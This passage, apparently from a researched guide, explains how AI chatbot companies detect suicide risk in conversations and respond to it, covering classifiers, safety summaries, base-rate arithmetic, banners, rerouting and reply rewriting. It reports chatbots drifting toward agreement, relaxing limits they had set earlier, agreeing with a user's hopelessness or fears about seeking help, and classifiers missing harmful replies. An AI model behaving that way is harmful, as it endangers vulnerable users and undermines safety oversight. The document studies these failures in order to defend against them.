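Claude's scores of 86% and 60%, nine months apart, are not directly comparable, because Anthropic regularly updates its tests and warns that a model's scores can differ from one card to the next. Some of the decline may still be real. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with this.

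The prompt raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 points, well beyond the margins of error. This is reassuring for people who use claude.ai, but less so for those who use another company's app built on the same model. If that company's system prompt doesn't cover suicide, the 60% figure may better reflect how the model behaves there. Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's reviewers also found that, across several kinds of harmful request, the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. In conversations about self-harm, it sometimes treated self-harm as a way of coping or agreed with the user's fears about seeking help, though the same replies also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. These are mild forms of the drift towards agreement. Anthropic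 partly corrected them by changing the system prompt before launch. It has since released a newer model, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade, so the September scores no longer describe its latest model.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October 2025. In difficult conversations where users expressed an intention to harm themselves, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. When users asked for self-harm instructions, it rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models had been getting wrong, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own cases and its own definition of a good reply.

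OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test that uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the warning signs are scattered. Typically, no single message reveals what the user intends, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on every set of these conversations. The test measures the right thing, but a company's own test is weaker evidence than one that outsiders have designed and run.

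### Notes that carry over to the next chat

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced safety summaries, which keep evidence of risk when a user starts a new chat. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual summary of them. If a later chat raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT receives the summary as part of its context. It may then refuse a dangerous detail, calm the situation or direct the user to help, even when the user's question would look ordinary by itself.

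The notes are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should use it.

OpenAI tested the May changes, which also included new training, on simulated high-risk conversations. In suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses increased by 50% within long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they increased by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. The 39% figure is the better measure of the notes' effect, because within a single conversation the model already has the earlier messages.

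OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers cannot tell from either figure how many failures remain. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave four in ten responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave one in ten.

The notes are also sometimes inaccurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that confuses a character in a user's short story with the user may make ChatGPT needlessly cautious, and one that leaves out a suicide plan may make the next chat look safer than it is.

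Greater caution can also cause problems. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of suicide risk. OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, but this does not show how the replies feel to someone in a crisis.

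Safety summaries also raise privacy concerns because they record some of the most sensitive facts about a person, who neither writes them nor asks for them. OpenAI promises to keep the notes "only for a limited time" but does not say how long. Its announcement also does not mention any way for users to read, correct or delete them.

Keeping a short note that a user has been suicidal adds less privacy risk if the company already stores the full conversations. But the note is easier to search for, pass on or misread than months of chat. It could also leak in a data breach, or a court could order the company to hand it over. Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to find out. If they learn that it keeps notes about suicidal thoughts, they may stop mentioning them, which would leave the system with less evidence to carry forward.

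## How does a separate classifier detect suicide risk and encouragement?

A classifier that runs outside the conversation avoids some of these problems. It doesn't write the replies, so it has no earlier agreement with the user to stay consistent with, and a company can retrain it without changing the chatbot. Companies use such classifiers to find users who may be in danger and to catch chatbot replies that encourage suicide, two jobs that people often confuse.

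### Users at risk and harmful replies

Input classifiers check the user's messages for suicide risk, and output classifiers check the chatbot's replies for encouragement. Sometimes only one of them may have something to flag. If a teenager writes that she wants to die, and the chatbot asks whether she is safe and gives a helpline number, only her message needs a flag. If a student asks a neutral question about the Stoics and the chatbot romanticises their suicides, only the reply needs one.

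| | Input classifier | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Should flag | A user who writes that they wish they were dead | A reply that agrees the user is a burden and better off dead |
| Should leave alone | A question about *Romeo and Juliet* | A refusal that mentions suicide and gives a helpline number |
| Typical result of a flag | A crisis banner | A blocked reply |

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free classifier for developers, lists three categories that matter here:

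- **self-harm**, for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm
- **self-harm/intent**, for a speaker who is harming themselves or intends to
- **self-harm/instructions**, for content that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it

The general, intent and instructions categories all include suicide and eating disorders. The intent category suits an input classifier, and the instructions category suits an output classifier. The general category is harder to use for either, because it groups a novel that depicts a suicide with a message that urges one.

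The guide also warns that an output classifier can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. This mistake could block the reply a suicidal teenager needs, so developers have to test the classifier on good replies about suicide as well as bad ones.

Meta's Llama Guard covers suicide and self-harm in a single category, listed as S11 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* gives the full definition: responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm", including suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. This definition is written for a chatbot's output. It doesn't cover a message from a boy who writes that he wants to die, because he hasn't encouraged anyone, though the model might flag it anyway. NVIDIA describes the later Llama Guard 4 as a filter for both inputs and outputs. A developer who runs it on users' messages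 should still check whether it detects distress or only requests for harmful content. Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions, so they can add distress if it is missing.

### What a second model adds and what it lacks

The main argument for a separate trigger is that chatbots often recognise distress without acting on it. SAFE-Teen found this with simulated teenagers, and *DistressBench* (2026) found it using 718 conversations by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In *DistressBench*, even the strongest chatbot failed to point the user to help in 15.9% of the conversations where it had recognised the distress. A classifier can trigger a banner in those conversations whatever the chatbot writes.

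A company can also tune the classifier without changing how the chatbot talks to users. However, lowering the classifier's threshold will show the banner to more users who do not need it.

The extra protection depends on whether the two models miss the same users. Suppose each misses 10% of users at risk. Together they would miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same people, in which case the second model adds nothing. Both kinds of model have trouble with indirect hints, so the real figure is probably between these two.

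The chatbot can also respond to cases that the classifier misses. In the real conversations from the mental health app Ash, the chatbot gave crisis resources in nearly all the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. Stamatis and colleagues do not report how often the classifier caught cases that the chatbot missed.

A separate model may also have less context. Ash's classifier checks the user's text but has no access to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts and the user types "yes", a classifier built this way cannot interpret the answer.

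Speed is a problem mainly for output classifiers. Chatbots usually display a reply while they are still generating it, but OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the reply is complete. A developer can wait for the scores before displaying the reply, which makes the chatbot feel slow, or display it as it is generated and risk having to withdraw it after a teenager has seen it.

The second model also adds to computing costs. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning about all kinds of risk, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

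### Writing the policy

Before training a classifier, developers have to decide what it should flag, including whether to count mentions of a suicide attempt three years ago, short stories about suicide, or questions about a suicidal friend.

*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians worked out such rules. Two psychologists, a psychology postdoc and a social worker labelled Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis, including self-harm and suicidal ideation. In the first three of ten rounds, two people labelled each post independently, and the team rewrote the guidelines where the two disagreed. By the third round, the team had separated active from passive ideation and ongoing crises from past ones, because an ongoing crisis needs a faster response.

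Datasets can define the same label differently. In CRADLE Bench, "active" requires explicit intent, a method or preparation. A person who thinks about suicide but has no plan would count as passive there, but as active under the definition many clinicians use. A classifier's score for "active ideation" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the classifier uses.

The clinicians labelled only the poster's own experiences, and they gave no label when the signs were unclear. This gives a clean test, but a classifier trained on such labels may fail to flag a post from a girl who writes that her best friend wants to die.

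Anthropic's classifier flags a wider range of conversations. It is a small model that scans active conversations on claude.ai. Anthropic says it flags possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. A protocol Anthropic publishes adds users who want to help someone else in distress. Flagging this broadly makes sense because the flag triggers a banner, and a worried friend can use a helpline number too. It would make much less sense if the flag triggered a call to the user's parents.

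Anthropic says it regularly evaluates these systems, but neither description includes figures for how often the classifier is right. Saltz and Leibowicz found that nearly all the AI companies they compared had public policies on suicide and self-harm, but fewer clearly documented their detection methods or how they measure success.

### Collecting and labelling examples

Developers can get examples from public posts, text that a language model writes, or their own users' chats. But people write differently on Reddit than they do to a chatbot, synthetic messages can be too tidy, and real chats are extremely private. Ash's makers trained their classifier on real usage data, so it should work well for Ash's users but perhaps less well for teenagers using a homework assistant.

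Clinicians rarely have time to label thousands of examples. Byun and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label about 4,000 more posts and kept the majority's answer. On 600 posts that clinicians had also labelled, the majority's answer matched every clinician label on 84.5% of them, compared with 82.2% for the best single model. So roughly one post in six had at least one wrong label, and a classifier trained on such labels can learn the errors. Gemini returned no usable answer for 14 of the 600 posts because its content filter blocked them. A company that uses a general-purpose model as a crisis detector should check for blocked answers, which could be mistaken for a finding of no risk.

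During training, software compares the classifier's score for each example with the correct label, then adjusts the classifier slightly to bring the score closer to the label. Developers keep some examples out of training to test the finished classifier on text it has not processed. *OneShield* (2025) used 80% of the examples to train a self-harm classifier for both users' prompts and chatbots' replies, 10% to check it during development and 10% for the final evaluation.

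### Small classifiers, larger models and combinations

A small classifier like this has to infer the rules from the examples because it never receives the policy itself, so changing the rules requires new labels and more training. A larger language model can instead take the written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text falls under it. Running one after the other works best for many companies.

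| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | Fast and cheap enough to check everything | Needs many labelled examples, and retraining when the policy changes |
| Larger model with a written policy | Staff can change the rules by editing the text | Slow and costly |
| Small classifier first, larger model second | The costly model checks only a small share of the text | The second model never receives what the first one misses |

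In October 2025, OpenAI released two models of the second kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) covers how to write the policy and how long to make it.

Such models are flexible but make mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a strict test in which a model applied several policies to the same text and failed if it got any of them wrong. The larger downloadable model passed 46.3% of the time, and OpenAI's internal version passed 52.2%. The test covers many subjects besides suicide. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that works from the policy alone.

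OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier with high sensitivity to pick out content that may concern self-harm, and a reasoning model then reviews it. Sometimes this second check runs while the conversation continues, so the user does not have to wait but may see a reply before the check is finished. In Ash's input classifier, a language model similarly verifies what a quicker model has flagged.

### How much of the conversation to check

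All the companies that Saltz and Leibowicz compared had at least a filter that checks each message on its own, but such a filter will miss a teenager whose signs of suicide risk are spread over an hour of messages.

Giving the classifier the whole conversation should help. In a small study by Liu and colleagues, gathering a user's messages into one prompt helped. But the extra text also causes some errors. Kalinich and colleagues found that models get worse at this task as a transcript gets longer.

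Checking the whole conversation after each message also takes more computation. In a chat of 300 messages, the classifier would cover about 150 times as much text as it would by checking each message once. Software can reuse some of the earlier computation. A company could also check the last few messages with a short summary of the rest, but the summary might leave out an important detail.

Frequent checks multiply false alarms as well. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and that a user sends 50 messages a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag that week is:

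1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

A specificity of 99.9% per message then becomes about 95% per user per week. Companies and researchers should say which figure they are reporting.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The rarity of suicidal users has an even larger effect. If 0.15% of 1,000,000 users in one week are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent, that is 1,500 people. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% would flag 1,425 of them and miss 75. The table shows how two levels of specificity would affect the other 998,500 users.

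| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| False flags | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12.5% | 58.8% |

Even at 99% specificity, only about one flag in eight is correct. Raising specificity to 99.9% brings that to nearly six in ten, because it cuts false flags by 90% without changing the number of correct ones.

A company usually cannot get from the first column to the second by raising the threshold, because a higher threshold also lowers sensitivity. It needs a better classifier or a second check. Suppose a slower model reviews the 11,410 flags in the first column, keeping 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 95% of the false ones. About 1,283 correct flags and 499 false ones remain, so 72% are now correct. The slower model reviews only 1.1% of users, but the number of missed users rises from 75 to 217. The real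 gain might be smaller, because the false flags that reach the second model are cases the first has already misclassified.

### Why a banner can appear sooner than a call to a parent

When the action taken is mild, the benefit of a correct flag outweighs the harm of a false one. In the example, the 9,985 users flagged by mistake would see a box with a helpline number and could ignore it. If the company instead called a parent each time, it would needlessly frighten nearly 10,000 families. Some of those calls would expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent who reacts badly.

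A simple rule captures the difference. If failing to act for a user at risk is *r* times as bad as acting needlessly, the company should act when the probability of risk is above:

1 / (1 + *r*)

Suppose the company considers failing to show a needed banner 99 times as bad as showing a needless one. It should then show the banner whenever the probability that it is needed is above 1%. If it considers a needless call to a parent as bad as a missed one, it should call only when the probability that the call is needed is above 50%. If one in eight flags is correct, the flags would justify banners but not calls.

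The values of *r* are moral judgments, and reasonable people will choose different ones. The rule also requires real probabilities. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that the text belongs in a category, so a developer should not assume that half of the messages with a score of 0.5 come from users at risk. To estimate the real probabilities, developers have to compare scores with the labels clinicians give to real messages.

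OpenAI's practice fits this pattern. Its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the company may notify parents in rare cases, when both its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Human review is also practical only if the classifier produces fewer flags. At the first column's rate, a service with 900 million weekly users would produce about 10 million flags a week. If each reviewer could handle 1,000 a week, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers.

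### How accurate classifiers are on single messages

The health technology company Verily built a filter for mental health crises and compared it with classifiers from OpenAI and NVIDIA. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports results on two sets of messages. The first contains 1,800 simulated messages, half of which involve one or more of eight kinds of crisis, such as suicide, abuse and psychosis. The second contains 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset on suicide and self-harm. Clinicians checked the labels in both sets.

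| Classifier | Simulated messages: sensitivity | Simulated messages: specificity | NVIDIA dataset: sensitivity | NVIDIA dataset: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |

OpenAI's 41.9% includes crises other than suicide, some of which its classifier has no category for, so it does not measure the classifier's sensitivity for suicide alone. The classifier caught 88.2% on the second set, which matches its categories better. NVIDIA's classifier had an advantage on that set because some of the messages came from its training data.

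The more important change is the fall in the Verily filter's specificity from 99.2% to 85.9%. The harmless messages in the first set covered topics such as appointments, insurance and test results, which are easy to tell from a crisis, while those in the second set were about mental health. With 0.15% of users at risk, about one flag in six would be correct at the higher specificity and about one in a hundred at the lower. Real traffic contains far more recipes and essays than messages about mental health, so live performance would probably fall between the two. Specificity is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless messages used in the test.

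*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) shows how much classifiers from different companies vary in how often they miss harmful questions and block harmless ones. Small versions of Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, a category that covers much more than suicide. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. OpenAI's classifier blocked almost no harmless questions, but it caught only 46% of the harmful ones.

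OpenAI's moderation classifier seems to be worse at detecting self-harm instructions than self-harm intent, according to OpenAI's own figures. *omni moderation information for developers* reports scores of 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions, on a measure that summarises precision across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The score depends partly on how common each category is in the test, so the gap may overstate the difference in how well the classifier detects them. If the difference is real, the classifier is weaker on the category that matters most when checking a chatbot's output.

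In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content that its safeguards should have blocked. It said that this usually happens "because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that it was tuning the thresholds. Lowering a threshold would catch dangerous replies that score just below it, but a threshold low enough to catch those that score close to zero would also block a great many harmless replies. To catch those low-scoring replies, the classifier needs better training or more context.

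### How accurate they are in conversations

Crisis detection is harder in dialogue. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn Reddit posts into 600 conversations of about 15 messages each, which clinicians labelled. An "alert" marks the first ambiguous sign of a crisis, and a "confirm" marks the point where the type of crisis becomes clear. The models had to label each new user message based on the conversation so far.

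The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, pooled over all types of crisis. For the message scores, a model had to put the right label on the right message. For the conversation scores, it only had to find the right labels somewhere in the conversation.

| Model | F1 by message | F1 by conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training on crisis conversations | 51.3 | 68.9 |
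| GPT-5.1 | 48.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, before that training | 43.8 | 63.4 |

The best models had scored about 85 on the single posts in CRADLE Bench. The two tests used different model versions and somewhat different labels, but the drop is large enough to suggest that conversations are harder to classify than single posts.

The per-message scores are stricter than most uses require. If a model flags a user one message late, the test counts both a miss and a false alarm, though a banner that appears one message late may still help. A score of 100 is also not a realistic target, because the clinicians did not fully agree with one another. Their agreement on messages with a crisis label was between 0.51 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

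The trained version of Qwen3-32B is promising for companies with small budgets. The model is fairly small and anyone can download it, and training on about 3,000 synthetic conversations was enough to bring it close to the leading commercial models of the time. When Byun and colleagues excluded ambiguous alerts and scored only explicit crises, its conversation-level F1 was 76.0, slightly higher than Claude's 75.1.

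Some of the untrained models would be unusable. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 24.5% of the messages that had no crisis label. Others made the opposite mistake and mostly answered "none". Companies have released much stronger models since, which would probably score higher, but a company still has to test the model it deploys.

### Hints, slang, fiction and other hard cases

In the dialogue study, every model did worst on alerts, the category for indirect hints of risk. When one user announced being "100 days clean", the clinicians took this as a sign of past self-harm, but all six models missed it. Models also read too much into some hints. When another user described bandaged cuts without saying what had caused them, most of the six immediately labelled them as self-harm, while the clinicians had marked only an alert.

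Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, built 1,308 texts that only imply suicidal thoughts, through hopeless or detached language. Eight widely used models performed poorly at recognising the risk. A language model wrote the texts and two people checked them, so they may not sound much like real teenagers. Since every text was meant to contain suicidal ideation, a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

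In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI for family caregivers, four models detected an average of 36.9% of explicit crisis statements and 13.8% of indirect ones. The test used only 17 scenarios and an automated judge, so the exact figures are weak evidence. *InvisibleBench* concludes that companies need fixed rules for responding to a crisis because a model's own detection is too unreliable. Fixed rules can guarantee a response to certain phrases, but they would do little for indirect statements, which the models missed more often.

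Teenagers invent new code words for suicide and self-harm, so a classifier trained last year may miss this year's. In the set of 1,800 messages from Nelson and colleagues, 8.6% of the crisis messages included slang or disguised wording, and more than half had errors in spelling, grammar or punctuation. But 91.1% stated the risk directly, so the filter's 99% sensitivity is little evidence of how well it detects hints. A model that works from a written policy is better suited to new slang, because staff can add a term to the policy in minutes.

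Fiction and jokes cause false positives. A teenager may write a story in which a character dies by suicide, or say that a maths test made them want to die. But some people disclose their own thoughts through a character or a joke, so it would be a mistake to treat all of this as harmless. Anthropic shows a banner for fiction, which is a reasonable compromise, but a banner after every exaggerated complaint about homework would soon become annoying. Researchers have begun to build datasets that separate casual mentions from serious intent, and some of these datasets use emoji as clues.

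A classifier needs a separate category for messages from users who are worried about a friend. The user may be safe while the friend is in danger, so it would be wrong to label the message "no risk" or to alert the user's parents. The "friend" could also be the user. A classifier cannot tell from one message, but the chatbot can ask whether the user is also having suicidal thoughts.

Most of the tests are in English. OpenAI's multilingual results for gpt-oss-safeguard come from a general knowledge exam, not a classification test. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% on the exam in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. If crisis detection follows the same pattern, teenagers who write in less common languages have weaker protection. Translating an English test would not be enough, because hints and slang differ between cultures. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) takes a better approach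 for Chinese by using messages from public Telegram group chats.

### Checking the classifier on real users

To find out what its classifier misses after release, a company needs reviewers to examine some of the conversations the classifier didn't flag.

Ash's makers checked their live classifier with the judge model from their audit. Of the 800 conversations the judge flagged, the live classifier had caught 456, and clinicians confirmed 80 real cases among the other 344. Even if all 456 were real cases, the live classifier caught only 85% of the real cases that the judge flagged, well below the 99% that the best filter achieved on simulated messages.

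The audit also showed that staffing can determine the threshold for review. In the September sample, clinicians reviewed conversations that received even one flag in the judge's four checks, and 231 of the 276 they reviewed contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians could not sustain that workload, so Stamatis and colleagues required three flags out of four for the December sample. The share of false alarms among reviewed conversations fell from 84% to 49%. The change seems to have been fairly safe, because none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags involved a user who needed crisis resources and did not get them.

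In the random sample of 600 conversations, 1% contained a real case. The judge's specificity was 99.2%, and six of its 11 flags were correct. On a general-purpose chatbot with 0.15% of users at risk, the same accuracy would make only about 15% of flags correct, close to the one in eight in the illustration.

These checks have to continue after launch. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, so a threshold that works today may need adjustment later.

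Random samples are the fairest way to measure what a classifier misses, but if 0.15% of users are at risk, clinicians would have to review the conversations of about 67,000 users to find 100 who are. They can save time by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold, but this would not find a message that the classifier scored at zero, as OpenAI's classifier did with the photograph Adam Raine sent on the day he died.

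## What should the system do once a message is flagged?

An input classifier flags a user's message before the chatbot replies, so the company can still change how the chatbot produces its reply. An output classifier flags the reply itself, which the company then has to block or repair. A crisis banner can appear in either case, and a few flags lead someone at the company to read the conversation.

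### Before the chatbot replies

The simplest action is for the company's software to insert a short hidden instruction before the model generates its reply. The instruction might state that the user may be thinking about suicide, and tell the model to ask about this, leave out anything about methods and suggest a helpline. The user gets an ordinary reply without extra delay.

SAFE-Teen, the Stanford test with simulated teenagers, gives some reason to expect this to work. A general safety prompt did not improve the models' responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, probably because the models first had to recognise the danger. A classifier can detect the danger, and the inserted text can list the steps to take. But a model does not always follow its instructions, especially when the user has been pushing against them for hours.

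Anthropic wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it can add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects certain requests. Its example was spam and malware, not suicide. OpenAI's safety summaries work similarly, but they give ChatGPT facts from earlier chats rather than instructions.

A company can also pass the conversation to a more careful model. OpenAI announced this for ChatGPT in September 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company saying that signs of "acute distress" can send a conversation to a reasoning model, which generates reasoning before it replies. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. They are slower and cost more to run, so it makes sense to save them for the conversations that need them.

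Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said later that month that the switch is temporary and applies to one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. Switching one message at a time is a weakness if a teenager mentions suicide and then returns to algebra, because the ordinary model may write the next reply and the system then depends on the classifier to catch the next hint.

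The careful model also takes over a conversation that another model has shaped. Models varied widely in how well they handled this in Anthropic's takeover test, so a company should test its careful model on troubled conversations already under way.

Some users dislike the switch, and Turley was responding to complaints from people who used GPT-4o. A person who has grown attached to one model may feel rejected when a less warm one answers their most painful message. Users also don't know what triggers the switch. The heise online article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out that it is not clear how sensitive a topic has to be.

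### After the chatbot has drafted a reply

If an output classifier flags a reply, the software can discard it and show one that staff wrote in advance. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. A prewritten reply is safe because clinicians can check every word beforehand, but it can't respond to what the user has just said.

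The software should also remove the blocked reply from the text the model receives next. Otherwise the model will treat it as something it has already told the user, and may write more replies like it.

Rewriting keeps more of the conversation. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, built a system for teenagers that repairs a reply after a chatbot has finished it. It works in three steps:

1. A small classifier sorts the user's message into one of five subjects, one of which is self-harm and mental health.
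2. The chatbot drafts a reply, and the system checks whether it is unsafe or is a bare refusal. It leaves all other replies alone.
3. A language model rewrites the faulty reply under rules for that subject. For self-harm, it removes any detail about methods. It then adds an acknowledgement of the user's distress, encouragement to seek support and, where needed, advice about immediate safety.

An and colleagues tested this on 513 prompts with four small open models, which gave 2,052 replies. Unsafe replies fell from 25 to 8, and refusals fell from 11.7% to 3.8% of all replies. Rewriting every reply worked less well, leaving 15 unsafe replies and a refusal rate of 9.1%. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, refused more often when all its replies were rewritten, perhaps because a model that often refuses prompts will also refuse to rewrite.

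For self-harm and mental health, the system turned 21 of 29 faulty replies into safe ones that were not refusals. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the other eight replies remained faulty. The classifier, which runs first, chose the right subject about 85% of the time, so roughly one message in seven would get the wrong rules. Automated judges did all the scoring, and Llama Guard decided which replies were unsafe, so any dangerous reply it missed would have counted as safe. The test also used single prompts, while the worst replies in the court cases came after months of conversation.

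A company can also interrupt the conversation. Pi, a chatbot for adults, does this when a conversation could encourage suicide or self-harm, according to Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025). Pi first acknowledges the user's distress and directs them to local crisis services, and it may then pause the chat.

### Replies that appear word by word

Blocking and rewriting work only if the user hasn't seen the reply yet, but most chatbots display each word as the model generates it. If a reply takes ten seconds to complete and the check runs at the end, a teenager may have up to ten seconds to read or screenshot something harmful before it disappears. In a spoken conversation, the software can't remove what the user has already heard.

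A company has three ways round this:

- **Hold the whole reply until the check ends.** This is the safest, but every user waits in front of an empty screen.
- **Check each sentence before it appears.** The delay is short. However, a sentence such as "You're right about that" is harmless or terrible depending on what the user wrote, so the classifier needs the conversation as well as the sentence.
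- **Hold replies only when the input classifier has flagged the user.** In the earlier illustration, with a specificity of 99%, only about 1.1% of users would notice slower replies in a given week.

The third option does not protect a user who has shown no sign of risk. If a student asked a neutral question about the Stoics and the reply romanticised the Stoics' suicides, the student would see all of it. It is probably best to check replies sentence by sentence for everyone and to hold the whole reply for users the system has flagged. When OpenAI described its blocking, it did not say whether a user might already have seen part of the reply.

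### Crisis banners

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes the banner beside a conversation, which lists helplines for the user's location from a directory that ThroughLine maintains. The banner may also link to a safety plan tool from the nonprofit Koko that takes about five minutes to complete. Anthropic doesn't send any part of the conversation to ThroughLine or Koko. The user can use or dismiss the banner without any consequence for their account.

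After showing a banner, Claude does not show another for about two hours. The wait keeps the banners from becoming a nuisance, but a crisis can get much worse in that time. A company could let a much higher score override the wait.

If the chatbot agrees that the user's family would be better off without them, a banner with a phone number does little to undo that reply. Banners also fail to appear when they should. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review for the maker of a wellness app, Moen (2026) mentions a health chatbot that showed its banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts.

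The table sets out who is known to do what. The right-hand column lists points that the companies' public descriptions leave open.

| Action | Known use | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Add text before the reply | OpenAI (safety summaries), Anthropic (instructions) | Whether a suicide flag in the current chat adds an instruction |
| Switch to a more careful model | OpenAI | How strong the signs must be |
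| Block a finished reply | OpenAI | How often it happens, and how much the user sees first |
| Rewrite the reply | CR4T, a research system | Whether any consumer chatbot does it |
| Show a crisis banner or panel | Anthropic, OpenAI | How many people use the helplines |
| Redirect, interrupt or pause the chat | Google's Gemini (as of February 2026), Inflection AI's Pi | How often it happens by mistake |

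### What a safe response contains

Most of these actions end in a reply, so someone has to decide what a good reply looks like. Clinicians have long had to decide how people with no medical training should respond to someone who may be suicidal. In one widely used method, QPR (question, persuade, refer), a teacher or friend learns to ask the person about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and take them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots might play this part and leave treatment to others.

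**The system should ask directly about suicide.** "Are you thinking about suicide?" is better than "Are you feeling unsafe?" because a frightened teenager can answer the second question without revealing suicidal thoughts. Asking plainly also shows that the subject is not too terrible to discuss.

**The system should acknowledge the pain without agreeing with the hopelessness.** A good therapist accepts that a patient feels like a burden, then suggests looking at the evidence together. A chatbot that has learned to please is most likely to go wrong by agreeing. A reply like "That makes sense, you've been a lot for them to deal with" sounds warm but confirms the belief that puts the person in danger.

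**The system should encourage the person to keep means of self-harm out of reach.** A clinician's safety plan includes making it harder for the person to get to anything they might use to hurt themselves. A chatbot can ask whether anything like that is nearby and whether someone else could look after it for now, without naming a method or asking for details.

**The chatbot should name a person the user can reach.** Advice like "talk to someone you trust" leaves the hardest part to the user. If a boy mentioned his aunt twenty messages ago, the chatbot can suggest contacting her and offer to help him write the first line of a text.

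The system should offer a helpline number that works in the user's country. Explaining what happens when somebody calls also helps. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that a helpline number is not a safety plan.

**The system should stay in the conversation.** Saltz and Leibowicz describe a study in which mental health professionals tested six chatbots for several of these behaviours. The chatbots often acknowledged the risk and expressed sympathy, but few consistently gave practical help or invited the user to keep talking. In October 2025, OpenAI published a sample reply to a frightened user with delusional beliefs. The reply suggests contacting a professional, a friend or 988, and ends by asking what feels most frightening.

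Keeping the conversation going can conflict with getting a teenager to talk to another person, since a question at the end of every reply can keep them typing. A question about contacting someone, such as "Have you been able to text her yet?", keeps the conversation open while encouraging the teenager to reach that person.

A chatbot does not need to fit all six elements into one message, because the reply would read like a leaflet. There is also no single correct wording. When OpenAI had clinicians judge replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, the clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies.

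### Does asking about suicide put the idea into someone's head?

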